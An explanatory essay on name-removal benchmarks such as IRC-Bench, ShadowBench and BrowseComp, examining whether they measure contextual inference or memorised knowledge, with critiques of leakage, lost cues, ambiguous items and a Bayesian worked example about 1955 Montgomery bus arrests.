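# Do benchmarks that remove names test reasoning from context or memorised knowledge?

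## Identifying something a text does not name

To test a language model by name removal, a researcher deletes or replaces the name of a person, place, event, work or organisation in a passage, then asks the model a question about the altered passage. Some benchmarks ask for the missing name. Others ask about something else, and hide names only so that the model cannot rely on what it learned in training about the people or things named.

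*IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) tests whether a model can supply the name missing from a passage. In one passage, a Japanese American remembering the Second World War describes "the surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii" as the event that changed everything. The narrator says that after December 7, 1941, suspicion and hatred grew, other Americans treated their fellow citizens as enemy aliens, and the attack led the government to issue an order and start the forced relocation. The model has to name the event, which is the attack on Pearl Harbor.

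A reader can identify the event by combining details. The date and the naval base point to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the relocation fits because the US government interned Japanese Americans in the months that followed. The attack is the target, which is the thing the model must identify after its name has been removed. The date, the base and the relocation are cues, which are details that narrow down the target.

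Some of those cues help more than others. The date is nearly enough for a reader who knows it, and so is the surprise attack on a Hawaiian naval base, although Aperstein and colleagues hold that recognition here depends on knowledge spread across the whole passage. One cue on their list, Executive Order 9066, is missing from the passage because the rewriting changed it to "an order".

### Names, aliases and coreference

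A named entity is a particular thing with a proper name, such as Rosa Parks or the Berkeley Fire of 1923. Software has long handled named entities in separate steps. Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them by type. Entity linking matches each name to an entry in a reference source such as Wikipedia, so it must handle aliases (other names for the same thing, such as "NYC" for New York City). Coreference resolution groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Rosa Parks" and a later "she".

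All of these methods start from a name. Perera, Mendes and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Implicit Entity Recognition in Clinical Documents* that recognition programs rely on signs such as capital letters and on lists of known names, linking programs use the name to shortlist candidates, and coreference programs tie pronouns and noun phrases back to an explicit mention. Given the Pearl Harbor passage, a coreference program could work out that "that attack" and the attack on the naval base are the same event, but it would still have only two descriptions of the event and no name for it.

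*Implicit Entity Linking in Tweets* (Perera, Mendes and colleagues, 2017) defines an implicit entity as one that a writer mentions without its name, a synonym, an alias or an abbreviation, and without an explicit mention elsewhere in the text that the reference could point back to. In the paper's formal description, an ordinary linking program receives the name as written, *s*, the type of entity, *c*, and the text, *t*, and returns the entity *e* with the highest probability P(*e* | *s*, *c*, *t*). When the name is missing, the program has only *c* and *t*, and the candidates can include every film or book in its knowledge base.

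Descriptions and aliases are harder to separate than that definition suggests. Hosseini, Mansouri and Bagheri (2022), in *A systemic functional linguistics approach to implicit entity recognition in tweets*, count a tweet about "the King of Pop" as an implicit mention of Michael Jackson, though the nickname is almost a second name. If a rewritten text still contains the target's name, an alias or a phrase that identifies the target nearly as directly, the benchmark has leakage, and a right answer shows very little about the ability to identify the target from a description.

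### Stored knowledge, textual evidence and shortcuts

Nobody could name Pearl Harbor from the passage without having heard of it. The passage contains the cues, but the reader has to supply the link from those cues to the name. A language model supplies it from stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can use without being shown it again. Papers often call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

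Models can answer from stored knowledge when the text does not contain the answer. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took the names of 995 well-known public figures and wrote short texts about ordinary people with those names. One text describes a person who has recently joined a community choir and practises every evening, but does not mention work, age or country. They told the models to use only information in the text, so the right label for occupation is "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three commercial models they tested, gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

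The models used stored knowledge where the text left out information. But when the text contradicted the celebrity's biography, for example by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models ever chose the remembered label.

Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid", and they judge separately whether the text supports each label and whether it is true of the named person. Someone who checked the unsupported labels against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them. Benchmarks that ask for a missing name have a similar weakness, because comparing the model's answer with the right name doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

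*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions. For example, an image classifier that has learned to look for grass may seem to recognise cows but miss one on a beach. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small neural network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned where the shapes were, and no test with the original layout could have revealed this, because using either position or shape would have given the right answer every time.

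Geirhos and colleagues add that the intended solution depends on who is judging. When a benchmark removes names, knowing what happened on December 7, 1941 is a fair premise for a model that has to name the event, but a shortcut in a reading test that aims to exclude outside knowledge.

### Hiding names to keep memory out

In a masking task, the researcher hides or replaces names so that the model must answer some other question from the text alone. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built one from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. Both sites printed bullet-point summaries with their stories. The researchers replaced one entity in a bullet point with a blank and had the model fill it from the article. One question was which producer would not press charges against the television host Jeremy Clarkson, and the answer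 was Oisin Tymon.

If the names are left in, a model can often answer without reading the article. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a headline about a hi-tech bra that helps "beat breast X". A program trained only on which words tend to follow which in the Daily Mail will fill in "cancer". The researchers wanted to exclude this kind of world knowledge and test whether a model could detect how the entities in one document relate to each other.

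Their procedure first uses a coreference program to group all the mentions of each entity. It then replaces every mention in a group with the same abstract marker, so that Clarkson becomes ent212 throughout, the BBC becomes ent381 and *Top Gear* becomes ent153. Finally, it reshuffles the markers each time it loads the example. Without the reshuffling, a model could learn over many articles what ent212 tends to do, and the marker would become a new name for Clarkson.

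Masking removed one unwanted source of answers, but Hermann and colleagues went too far in concluding that the only strategy left was to use the document and that scores on their data therefore measured reading comprehension. By their own count, the most frequent entity in a CNN article was the right answer 30.5% of the time, and the answer was among the five most frequent entities 70.6% of the time. A program can count markers without understanding a sentence, and later researchers found other shortcuts in the dataset.

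Other researchers chose not to remove names. In the Children's Book Test, which Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Goldilocks Principle*, a model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and picks the missing word in the next one from ten candidates. Hill and colleagues kept the names because they hoped to reward models that could use background knowledge as well as the text.

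Masking now has practical uses. Wang and Song found that replacing each name with "person" eliminated the borrowed labels in their study, though it somewhat reduced performance when the task was to label gender. In finance, masking is meant to reduce look-ahead bias, where a model's assessment of an old headline may reflect training data about what later happened to the company. Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names in headlines in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, but noted that most models can still identify the firm in "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone".

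William Mullins of UC San Diego and co-authors go further with a procedure called entity neutering. One language model repeatedly masks the identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer recognise the company. Across more than 500,000 financial news articles, models then identified the firm no more often than chance. However, removing this much can also remove meaning. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs, which would be a modest cut at a giant retailer but a collapse at a firm with 12,000 employees. A reader who does not know the firm cannot judge how serious the layoffs are.

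Mullins and co-authors treat a model naming the company as a sign that the masking has failed, whereas IRC-Bench counts naming the target as a success. This makes the two kinds of result easy to confuse. A score may fall after masking because the mask removed information needed to answer the question, so a lower score does not show that a model is bad at working out identities from cues. Masking also gives the least protection against models that are very good at working out identities.

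### Asking for the missing name

In a recovery task, the removed or absent name is the answer. Research on these tasks began with texts whose writers had left the name out themselves. In clinical notes, Perera and colleagues found phrases such as "reaccumulation of fluid in extremities", which a medical reader understands as edema. In a sample of 300 documents, 35% of mentions of edema and 40% of mentions of shortness of breath were implicit. Some phrases implied that a condition was absent, such as a doctor's note that a patient's breathing had become unlabored.

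In tweets, unlike in medical definitions, the right answer can change while the words stay the same. "Space movie" probably meant *Gravity* in autumn 2013 and *The Martian* in autumn 2015. Perera and colleagues report that 21% of film mentions and 40% of book mentions are implicit, although their ratio for books, two implicit tweets for every five explicit ones, works out at about 29%. *Knowledge will Propel Machine Understanding of Content* (2017) suggests that writers may leave out a thing's name because they want to describe it or stress one of its features.

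Perera and colleagues built a program that combined clues in a tweet to identify a film the tweet did not name. It took each film's clues from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and from recent tweets that did name the film. Each clue had a specificity of log(*N* / *N<sub>c</sub>*), where *N* is the number of films in the program and *N<sub>c</sub>* is the number linked to that clue, so clues shared by few films counted for more. To score a film, the program multiplied each clue's specificity by how often the clue appeared in tweets about that film, then added up the results for every clue in the new tweet. The highest-scoring films went to a second ranking stage.

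It put the right film or book first about 61% of the time. Without the recent tweets, the figure fell to 51.7% for films and 50.0% for books, so up-to-date outside knowledge helped. The scoring rule adds up the evidence, so one rare clue can outweigh several that point elsewhere.

Hosseini and Bagheri (2021), in *Learning to rank implicit entities on Twitter*, extended the work to six types of entity, including people, places and events. In one example, someone asks how Linklater chose the family he wanted to follow. The tweet names the director Richard Linklater, but it is about his film *Boyhood*. Like most work of this kind, the study assumed that every tweet tested had an unnamed target. Hosseini and colleagues later treated detecting such a target as a separate task, which recovery benchmarks usually do not include.

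The benchmarks of 2026 differ from these in how the name came to be missing. Aperstein and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries of oral-history interviews without the target's name, producing 25,136 short narratives. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) uses single facts and replaces the person's name and pronouns with "the subject". The model has to work out who the subject is from one fact to choose another fact about the same person. It never has to give the name as its answer, though some models write it down while reasoning.

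Suppose a model reads the passage about the naval base and answers "the attack on Pearl Harbor". It may have combined the date, the place and the relocation, using stored knowledge only for the premises (contextual inference). It may have recognised the interview from its training data (source recall). It may have associated the date with the famous name, regardless of the other cues (single-cue association). Or it may have relied on a surface shortcut, a pattern in the wording, format or answer choices that predicts the answer without any understanding of the cues. In other passages, it may have got the name through leakage. All these routes produce the same answer and earn the same mark, so a correct answer alone does not show which one the model used.

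## How benchmark authors remove the names

A model may fail to name the attack on Pearl Harbor because it cannot combine the cues, or because removing the name also removed a cue that the answer depended on. To tell which, a reader has to know how the benchmark's text was made. IRC-Bench uses a language model to rewrite passages, ShadowBench replaces the name with a fixed phrase, and BrowseComp uses questions that were written without the name.

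### IRC-Bench: a model rewrites a summary

Aperstein and colleagues started with 1,994 oral-history transcripts from 11 collections. The largest holds 517 interviews with military veterans, and others cover immigration, the Great Depression and the civil rights movement. In the first of five stages, they cleaned the transcripts and removed the interviewers' questions.

In the second stage, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the named people, places, organisations, events, works and military units in each transcript and guessed the title of the Wikipedia article for each. Software then matched the titles to entries in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and collected up to ten aliases for each entry. This produced 31,284 mentions.

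In the third stage, the same model wrote a summary of three to five sentences for each named thing in a transcript, producing 25,161 summaries from 1,601 transcripts. It wrote each one in the first person, as if the interviewee were telling the story, and used the name. The names are later removed from these summaries, so a model taking the test never reads the interviewee's own words.

The fourth stage is the rewriting. Aperstein and colleagues give five rules for it:

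- remove the target's name and all obvious aliases
- keep the first-person voice
- keep every contextual cue, including dates, places, related events, roles and people
- add no new information
- keep to three to five sentences

The actual instructions to GPT-4.1-mini include two more requirements. The model should replace the name with a natural description, and a knowledgeable reader should still be able to identify the target.

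It is hard to follow all of these instructions at once, because a description may need information that the passage doesn't contain. The named version of the Pearl Harbor passage does not mention Hawaii, a naval base or a surprise. GPT-4.1-mini added all three, either from stored knowledge or from the worked example in its instructions, which is also about Pearl Harbor. In another passage it replaced "Montgomery Ward" with "a national department store", although the named version says only that the narrator did pricing and warehouse work there. Aperstein and colleagues say that the descriptions come from the surrounding context, but these details do not. Some of the cues in IRC-Bench are therefore one language model's associations with the name, which may make the target easier to identify for other models that have learned similar associations.

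After the rewriting, a program searched each text for the target's name and its Wikidata aliases. It removed 25 texts and left 25,136, with 12,337 different targets. The fifth stage automatically checked the texts for leakage, sufficient cues and natural wording. The paper gives the same total before and after this stage, so the check does not seem to have removed any texts.

### ShadowBench: the name becomes "the subject"

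Maharjan and Liu replaced names with "the subject", a much blunter replacement. They took the January 1, 2023 versions of Wikipedia articles about people in technology, tennis and acting, so that the facts would probably be in the training data of the models they planned to test. They used software to pick out sentences with many dates, organisations, products and titles of works.

The replacement "the subject" adds no clue to the missing name, unlike "a naval base in Hawaii". The method therefore depends on choosing sentences that already contain enough detail to identify one person. "The subject won a tournament in 2009" could describe thousands of people.

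Maharjan and Liu made that choice by hand. They measured how strict the process was on ten people, whose articles contained 2,697 sentences. Automatic filters removed a third of the sentences, and only 2.1%, a few dozen, remained after the manual audit. ShadowBench includes a sentence only if a person approves it, whereas IRC-Bench keeps any text unless a program finds a fault with it.

Each question then pairs two of the remaining facts about a person, with one as the description and the other as the right option. In one of the paper's examples, the description concerns the Hyperloop and the right option concerns Neuralink, and Elon Musk links the two. Each fact can serve as the description for each of the others, so *N* facts about a person give *N*(*N* − 1) questions, and eight facts give 56. This method produced 7,074 questions from 481 people.

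If one of the eight facts were false, it would appear in 14 of the 56 questions, seven times as the description and seven times as the right answer. A description that fits two people is less of a problem than it would be in IRC-Bench, because the second person only matters if one of the wrong options is true of them. Maharjan and Liu also matched the wrong options to the right one by era and gender, to prevent some shortcuts.

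### BrowseComp: the question starts from the answer

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions for AI agents that search the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writer of each question chose a person, place or thing, selected properties that together should fit nothing else, and asked for whatever had all of them. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s in which one actor was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent more than 30 years in law enforcement.

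Each of those clues is weak alone, since many series had an actor from Tennessee. Let *C*<sub>1</sub> be the set of all series that satisfy the first clue, *C*<sub>2</sub> the set that satisfy the second, and so on. The author wants the sets to have exactly one member in common:

*C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *C*<sub>*n*</sub> = {*a*}

The author can easily ensure that the answer *a* belongs to every set by taking the clues from facts about *a*. Showing that nothing else belongs to every set is much harder. Someone would have to check the casts of all the decade's short-lived series, including minor actors' birthplaces and their fathers' careers. Usually, the author is confident that the answer is unique only because they have not thought of another.

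The authors also checked that the questions were difficult. They kept a question only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes and if ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also failed. These tests exclude easy questions, but they would not exclude a question that nobody could answer.

### Names that stay in the text

Aperstein and colleagues' string filter found the target's name or an alias in 25 of 25,161 texts (0.1%). They then used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check 500 texts from the benchmark's test set for leakage. All 500 had passed the filter, but GPT-4o flagged 34 (6.8%). If that rate held for the whole benchmark, about 1,700 texts would contain a leak.

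Aperstein and colleagues attribute the difference to a broader standard, but they asked the judge only whether the name or an obvious alias still appeared verbatim. The alias lists may explain part of the difference, since Wikidata had no alias for 48.8% of the targets, and for those the program could only search for the main name. GPT-4o may also have wrongly flagged some leaks because it was given the name. The 500 judgments are public, so someone could settle this by reading the 34 cases. The researchers used the judge's figure as a warning and did not use it to filter the benchmark.

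Both checks can miss a phrase that identifies the answer as exactly as its name would. In one passage, the narrator was born in "the capital city of Germany" in the early 1930s and left with the family in 1938. The answer is Berlin, which a model can get without either date, but no alias list would include that phrase. A near-equivalent does not always help a model, however. For "the bishop of a diocese in eastern Washington", where the answer was Bishop of Spokane, GPT-4o answered "West Point".

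Human reviewers can catch leaks of this kind. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that an agent must answer by searching about 40 million documents. To avoid giving away which documents to open, annotators replaced identifying terms by hand. For example, they replaced "Vadir", the abbreviation in the name of one government dataset, with a description of violent incidents in New York City's public schools. Another person then checked each question for leaks and changes in meaning, and an annotator with doctoral-level training made the final decision. This work is slow, and the full benchmark has 1,007 questions, compared with 25,136 in IRC-Bench.

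### Cues that disappear

IRC-Bench requires the rewriting model to keep every cue, but the model dropped some of the best ones, even in the examples that Aperstein and colleagues chose to print.

| Target | Named version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor | Executive Order 9066 | an order |
| Berkeley Fire of 1923 | Berkeley, California | a California city |
| Rosa Parks | E. D. Nixon | a local leader |

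The loss of Berkeley was hard to avoid because the rules require the model to keep places but leave out any part of the target's name, and Berkeley is both. Many events take their names from places or dates, so this conflict must come up often.

The other two changes were unnecessary. GPT-4.1-mini had to remove only the name of the attack on Pearl Harbor in one case and of Rosa Parks in the other, but it also changed Executive Order 9066 and E. D. Nixon, the civil rights organiser who telephoned the narrator about the arrest. It seems to have removed names in general instead of the one it was given.

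Removing the other names makes the target harder to find, but it can also make the question unclear. The Rosa Parks passage now mentions two unnamed people, a woman who refused to give up her seat and a local leader who made a telephone call. The model must identify the named entity that the text implicitly refers to, but the prompt doesn't specify whether this is a person, a place or an event. A model that answered "E. D. Nixon" would have correctly identified the local leader but would get no credit.

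A similar case involved a passage about remote healthcare during a viral outbreak. The target was telehealth, and Aperstein and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer, "COVID-19 pandemic", as a model error. But the passage also refers to the pandemic without naming it, so GPT-4o identified a missing name and could not have determined that the target was a different one.

One of the cues left in the same set of examples is false. Both versions of the Rosa Parks passage date her arrest to December 5, 1955, but police arrested her on December 1, and the bus boycott began on the 5th. The wrong date would give a model that checks every cue a reason to reject the right answer, but it would not affect a model that relies only on the bus seat.

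We do not know how often the rewriting loses a cue. Aperstein and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of all 500 texts to judge, but did not ask it to compare the cues.

### Texts that fit several answers

A rewritten text can be free of leaks, keep every cue and still not identify its target. In the Montgomery Ward passage, someone leaves the Navy in 1966 and takes a non-union warehouse job "at a national department store in Redwood City". Sears and J. C. Penney were also national department store chains in 1966, and nothing in the passage rules them out. Only the name distinguished Montgomery Ward from its competitors in the original. No rewrite that followed the rules could have identified the target, so the item should have been dropped.

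Before some of the tests, the researchers showed models five solved examples, one of which has the same fault. The narrator grew up in a "bustling metropolis with towering skyscrapers", and the answer is New York City, but Chicago also fits. A model can learn from such an example to name the most famous candidate when the cues don't identify a single answer.

Answer-first questions have more clues but are still often ambiguous. The best evidence comes from *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), which used BrowseComp's method to write questions for the Chinese-language web. Ten annotators with postgraduate degrees wrote 480 questions, combining conditions such as time, place and category so that only one answer would fit. Other annotators then tried to answer each question with a search engine, and the researchers dropped 76 that someone solved within ten minutes.

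That left 404 questions, each written by someone who believed its answer was unique. Zhou and colleagues gave them to several of the best AI systems available and had annotators check whether any unintended answers also met all the conditions. They found at least one such answer for 115 questions (28%). The true share was probably higher, since the annotators could only check answers that an AI system had proposed.

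The original BrowseComp has errors of this kind too, though perhaps fewer. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each question into its separate requirements and had a model look for evidence that a proposed answer met each one. They found errors in ten of 200 questions (5%) from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. In some, the official answer failed a requirement, and in others more than one answer met them all. This rate is not directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 28%, because the *FineVerify* audit covered a finished benchmark and was meant to demonstrate a method for choosing answers.

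### Can anyone solve the passages?

Aperstein and colleagues tried to find out how many IRC-Bench passages a reader could solve. They had GPT-4o rate the same 500 texts on how natural the wording was, whether the cues were sufficient, and whether it could identify the target from the rewritten version alone. The wording scored 4.87 out of 5, but cue sufficiency averaged only 3.0, where 3 means a reader with expertise could possibly identify the target.

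On the question of whether it could recover the target, GPT-4o's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Yes | 5.8% |
| Probably | 36.2% |
| Possible with expertise | 7.2% |
| Unlikely or no | 50.8% |

Aperstein and colleagues add the top two rows and call 42.0% of the passages recoverable. The prompt they printed does not list "possible with expertise" as an answer to this question, so it is unclear how 36 passages received it. No human rated any of the passages, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

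If these figures are right, about half the benchmark's passages probably cannot be solved, and failure on them does not measure a model's ability to infer. In one printed example, the target is Solomon Goodman, but the text's description of him as a great-grandfather who left Lithuania in the early 1900s and later sent for his family fits a great many people.

But the figures are not a good estimate, because the judge was given the answers. The prompt gave GPT-4o the target's name and type and the named version of the text, then asked whether it could have identified the target without them. It never had to produce a name. A reader who knows that the answer is Montgomery Ward can see that the warehouse, the department store and Redwood City all fit, and has no reason to think of Sears. The named version also contains the cues removed in rewriting, so a judge could give the rewritten text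 credit for "Berkeley" even though the word is gone.

Knowing the answer probably makes a judge too generous, though it could make the judge too harsh on passages where a solver would correctly guess the most famous candidate. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so Aperstein and colleagues could have checked its verdicts directly against its own answers to these passages.

They compared overall rates instead. Their best text-generating system, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, which they had trained further on the task, gave the right name or a listed alias for 41.4% of the test passages. This is within a percentage point of 42.0%, so they suggest the best systems are close to the limit the cues allow.

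Two equal percentages can describe different passages. In a sample of 500, the judge would call 210 passages recoverable and the system would answer about 207 correctly. If the judge predicts well which passages the system can solve, nearly all of those 207 are among the 210. If its verdicts are unrelated to what the system can solve, only about 87 are (42.0% of 207). The same totals could also occur with no overlap, since 210 and 207 add up to less than 500.

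The closeness also depends on the scoring rule. The same system scores 38.9% when only the exact name counts and 51.6% under the loosest rule, which accepts answers that share enough words with the correct answer.

Other results in the paper suggest that the limit is higher than 42%. Aperstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a search program that ranks descriptions of all 12,337 targets by their similarity to the passage. Of the 4,633 test passages, GPT-4o got 1,204 right that the search program missed, and the search program got 626 right that GPT-4o missed. Their overall scores imply that both were right on about 420 more, so at least one succeeded on about 2,250 passages, or 48.6%. Neither was the best system in the study. This comparison used looser scoring, the search program had the advantage of a fixed list, and some answers may have been lucky. Even so, different systems solve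 different passages, so the best single score does not show how many are solvable.

### Blind solvers and rival answers

To find out whether a passage is solvable, someone who has not seen the answer has to try to solve it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 search questions about recent events, used solvers who had not helped write the questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions they tried from the original BrowseComp and 31% of those from the new set.

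A correct answer from a blind solver is good evidence that a question can be solved, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the solver may not have known enough. This matters especially for IRC-Bench, whose targets include the boxer Lou Ambers. Most readers could not name him from any description, but a boxing historian might do so at once. A fair test would need solvers who know the relevant period and place or can look things up, and would have to record which passages each of them solved.

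Blind solving does not rule out other answers, since a solver may find the intended one by luck. Someone has to search for other answers and check them. In LiveBrowseComp, four AI models each answered every question eight times with search tools. People then checked every distinct answer against all the conditions and removed the question if any answer other than the intended one fitted. The researchers still say they cannot guarantee uniqueness, which follows from the logic of the sets described above.

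IRC-Bench already has material for such a search, because it tested 19 set-ups and each produced thousands of wrong answers. It used GPT-4.1-mini to sort 200 wrong answers from each of six set-ups into categories such as "wrong type" and "same type, related". No category covered answers that fit the passage as well as the official one. If a model had answered "Sears" to the Montgomery Ward passage, the analysis would have counted that as the model's mistake, when the fault was in the passage.

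Where human solvers are too expensive, a model can do some of the checking, as long as it isn't shown the answer. In *ReverseMath* (2026), researchers hide a value in a maths problem and ask for it. A checking model is given only the altered problem and must either work out the hidden value or report that the problem has no unique answer or that the text reveals the value. A program then compares its solution with the hidden value and rejects the problem if they differ. However, this also rejects sound problems that the checking model cannot solve. If Aperstein and colleagues had used GPT-4o in this way, they would have kept only the roughly one-third of IRC-Bench that GPT-4o can already answer, including any passages where it guessed correctly.

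## What a correct answer requires: evidence in the text and knowledge of the world

Surface shortcuts, source recall, single-cue association and contextual inference each depend on a different feature of the text, so researchers can tell them apart by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

### What each route predicts

A surface shortcut depends on wording or format. Suppose the phrase "a bustling metropolis" nearly always referred to New York City in one benchmark. A model that had learned this would answer "New York City" for a passage about Chicago that used the phrase, and might fail to identify New York in a passage without it.

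*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between verbatim memory, for exact words, and gist memory, for meaning. A model uses verbatim memory if it names the speaker of a line because it has memorised the television script, and gist memory if it does so because it knows how that character treats her friends. Source recall depends on recognising the passage, so it relies on verbatim memory, while contextual inference can draw its premises from gist memory.

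The table shows how each route responds to two kinds of change.

| Route | If the wording changes but the cues stay | If one cue changes so that the passage fits another target |
|---|---|---|
| Surface shortcut | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
| Source recall | The answer survives until the passage is unrecognisable | The answer stays the same |
| Single-cue association | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same, unless the model was using that cue |
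| Contextual inference | The answer stays the same | The answer changes to the new target |

A model may use different routes on different passages, so a benchmark score can combine results from all four. Sometimes one cue is nearly enough, like the date in the Pearl Harbor passage. Single-cue association gives a wrong answer only when other cues point to a different answer, and few benchmark passages contain such a conflict.

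Aperstein and colleagues define their task as one in which no continuous stretch of the passage identifies the target, but the cues together do. To check this, they gave GPT-4o 200 passages, first whole and then one sentence at a time. It named the target 33.5% of the time from whole passages and 12.9% of the time from single sentences. They conclude that the model has to combine cues from across the passage.

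The drop in accuracy from 33.5% on whole passages to 12.9% on single sentences does not show that GPT-4o combined evidence from several sentences. If every right answer came from one decisive sentence, accuracy on single sentences would be 33.5% divided by the number of sentences, or about 17% for two-sentence passages and 11% for three-sentence ones. The examples printed in the body of the paper have two or three sentences, and 12.9% lies between those figures. It must be an average over sentences, because 12.9% of 200 passages is not a whole number. It would be more informative to take the 67 passages that GPT-4o solved whole and count how many it could also solve from their best single sentence. Even that would not isolate one cue, since the first sentence of the Rosa Parks passage contains a date, a city, the refusal to give up a seat and the boycott.

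### A probability model

Cues usually make some candidates more likely than others without settling the matter. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability that a candidate *e* is the target after the solver has read cues *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*n*</sub>:

P(*e* | *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>) ∝ P(*e*) × P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *e*) × … × P(*c*<sub>*n*</sub> | *e*)

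The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each candidate's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values for all candidates.

P(*e*) is the prior, the chance that *e* is the target before the solver has read any cues. Rosa Parks has a higher prior than most of her neighbours because people talk about her more. Each P(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *e*) is a likelihood, the chance that a text about *e* would contain the cue *c*<sub>*i*</sub>.

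Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent once the target is fixed, meaning that if we know who the text is about, finding one cue doesn't change the probability of finding another. This assumption is often false for real texts, because writers repeat themselves and one mistake can lead to another.

The formula describes which answer the evidence supports, but a language model could reach the same answers through a different internal calculation.

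The solver needs stored knowledge for both the prior and the likelihood. The passage does not state how often people talk about Rosa Parks, which affects the prior, or when police arrested her, which affects the likelihood of a date. A solver who has never heard of a candidate in effect gives that person a prior of zero, and no number of cues can raise it. A solver who knows the name but not when the arrest happened cannot use a date in the passage as evidence. So even careful removal of names cannot make a recovery task free of stored knowledge.

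Benchmarks can supply some of the knowledge themselves. The search programs tested on IRC-Bench choose from a fixed list, so they don't have to generate the candidates. After training on the task, one such program ranked the right target first for 30.0% of passages when it had only the names, and for 35.4% when it also had short descriptions. Without the descriptions, it relied on the names and whatever it had learned about them, though a name such as "Berkeley Fire of 1923" is itself a description.

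The two terms also give two reasons for failure. If the cues are not distinctive, many candidates have similar likelihoods, and even a well-informed solver would struggle. If the model lacks the relevant facts, it may fail even when the passage is solvable. With five solved examples in its prompt, GPT-4o named 45% of organisations but only 24% of people. Aperstein and colleagues suggest that people often have less distinctive cues and that many are too obscure to appear much in training data, but the scores do not separate these two explanations.

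### Three arrests in Montgomery

The following example is the author's own, and its probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested at least three women in 1955 for keeping their seats on segregated buses. According to The Vindicator's *Forgotten figures in '50s bus boycott*, they arrested Claudette Colvin on March 2 and Mary Louise Smith on October 21. They arrested Rosa Parks in December. Sources disagree about how many other women to count. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Browder v. Gayle* lists five women, not including Parks, whom police had arrested before a lawsuit in early 1956. The example includes only Colvin, Smith and Parks.

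Suppose a passage says only that police in Montgomery arrested a woman for refusing to give up her seat. This description fits Rosa Parks, Claudette Colvin and Mary Louise Smith equally well, so the likelihoods are equal and the answer depends only on the priors. If the solver's priors are 0.95 for Parks, 0.04 for Colvin and 0.01 for Smith, because Parks is far better known, it should answer "Rosa Parks" with 95% confidence.

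Another cue is that the arrest was in March. Its likelihood is 0.99 for Colvin and 0.01 for each of the others. The likelihood for the others is above zero because people misremember dates, especially in interviews decades later.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of "March" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudette Colvin | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.0396 | 80.5% |
| Mary Louise Smith | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
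| Rosa Parks | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 19.3% |

Colvin rises from 4% to about 80%. A solver that ignores the date and associates Montgomery and a bus seat with Rosa Parks still answers "Rosa Parks".

Evidence of the same strength leaves the answer less certain when the target is Smith. If the passage gives the month as October, and the likelihoods are again 0.99 for Smith and 0.01 for the other two women, the probability of Smith is only 50%, with Parks at 48%. The less famous the target, the more evidence a solver needs before it should reject the more famous candidate. A model that answers "Rosa Parks" to the October passage may therefore have used every cue but given Parks a slightly higher prior than the one assumed here.

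The formula also assumes that the cues are independent. If the March passage also gives the woman's age as fifteen, which was Colvin's age, and that cue has the same likelihoods as "March", the probability that she is Colvin rises to 99.8%. The formula would give the same figure for a passage containing "March" and "that spring", but the figure would be too high because the second phrase repeats information from the first.

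A benchmark can easily fail to detect a solver that ignores dates. Suppose 100 passages are distributed according to the priors, with 95 about Parks, four about Colvin and one about Smith, and all the dates are correct. A solver that uses the dates gets all 100 right, but one that always answers "Rosa Parks" still gets 95. If each woman had the same number of passages, the second solver would get a third right. Famous targets are common in any collection that reflects what people talk about, so a high score may come largely from the priors.

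### The wrong date in IRC-Bench

The Rosa Parks passage dates her arrest to December 5, but the US National Archives' *An Act of Courage, The Arrest Records of Rosa Parks* dates it to December 1. Aperstein and colleagues list the wrong date as one of the cues to the answer.

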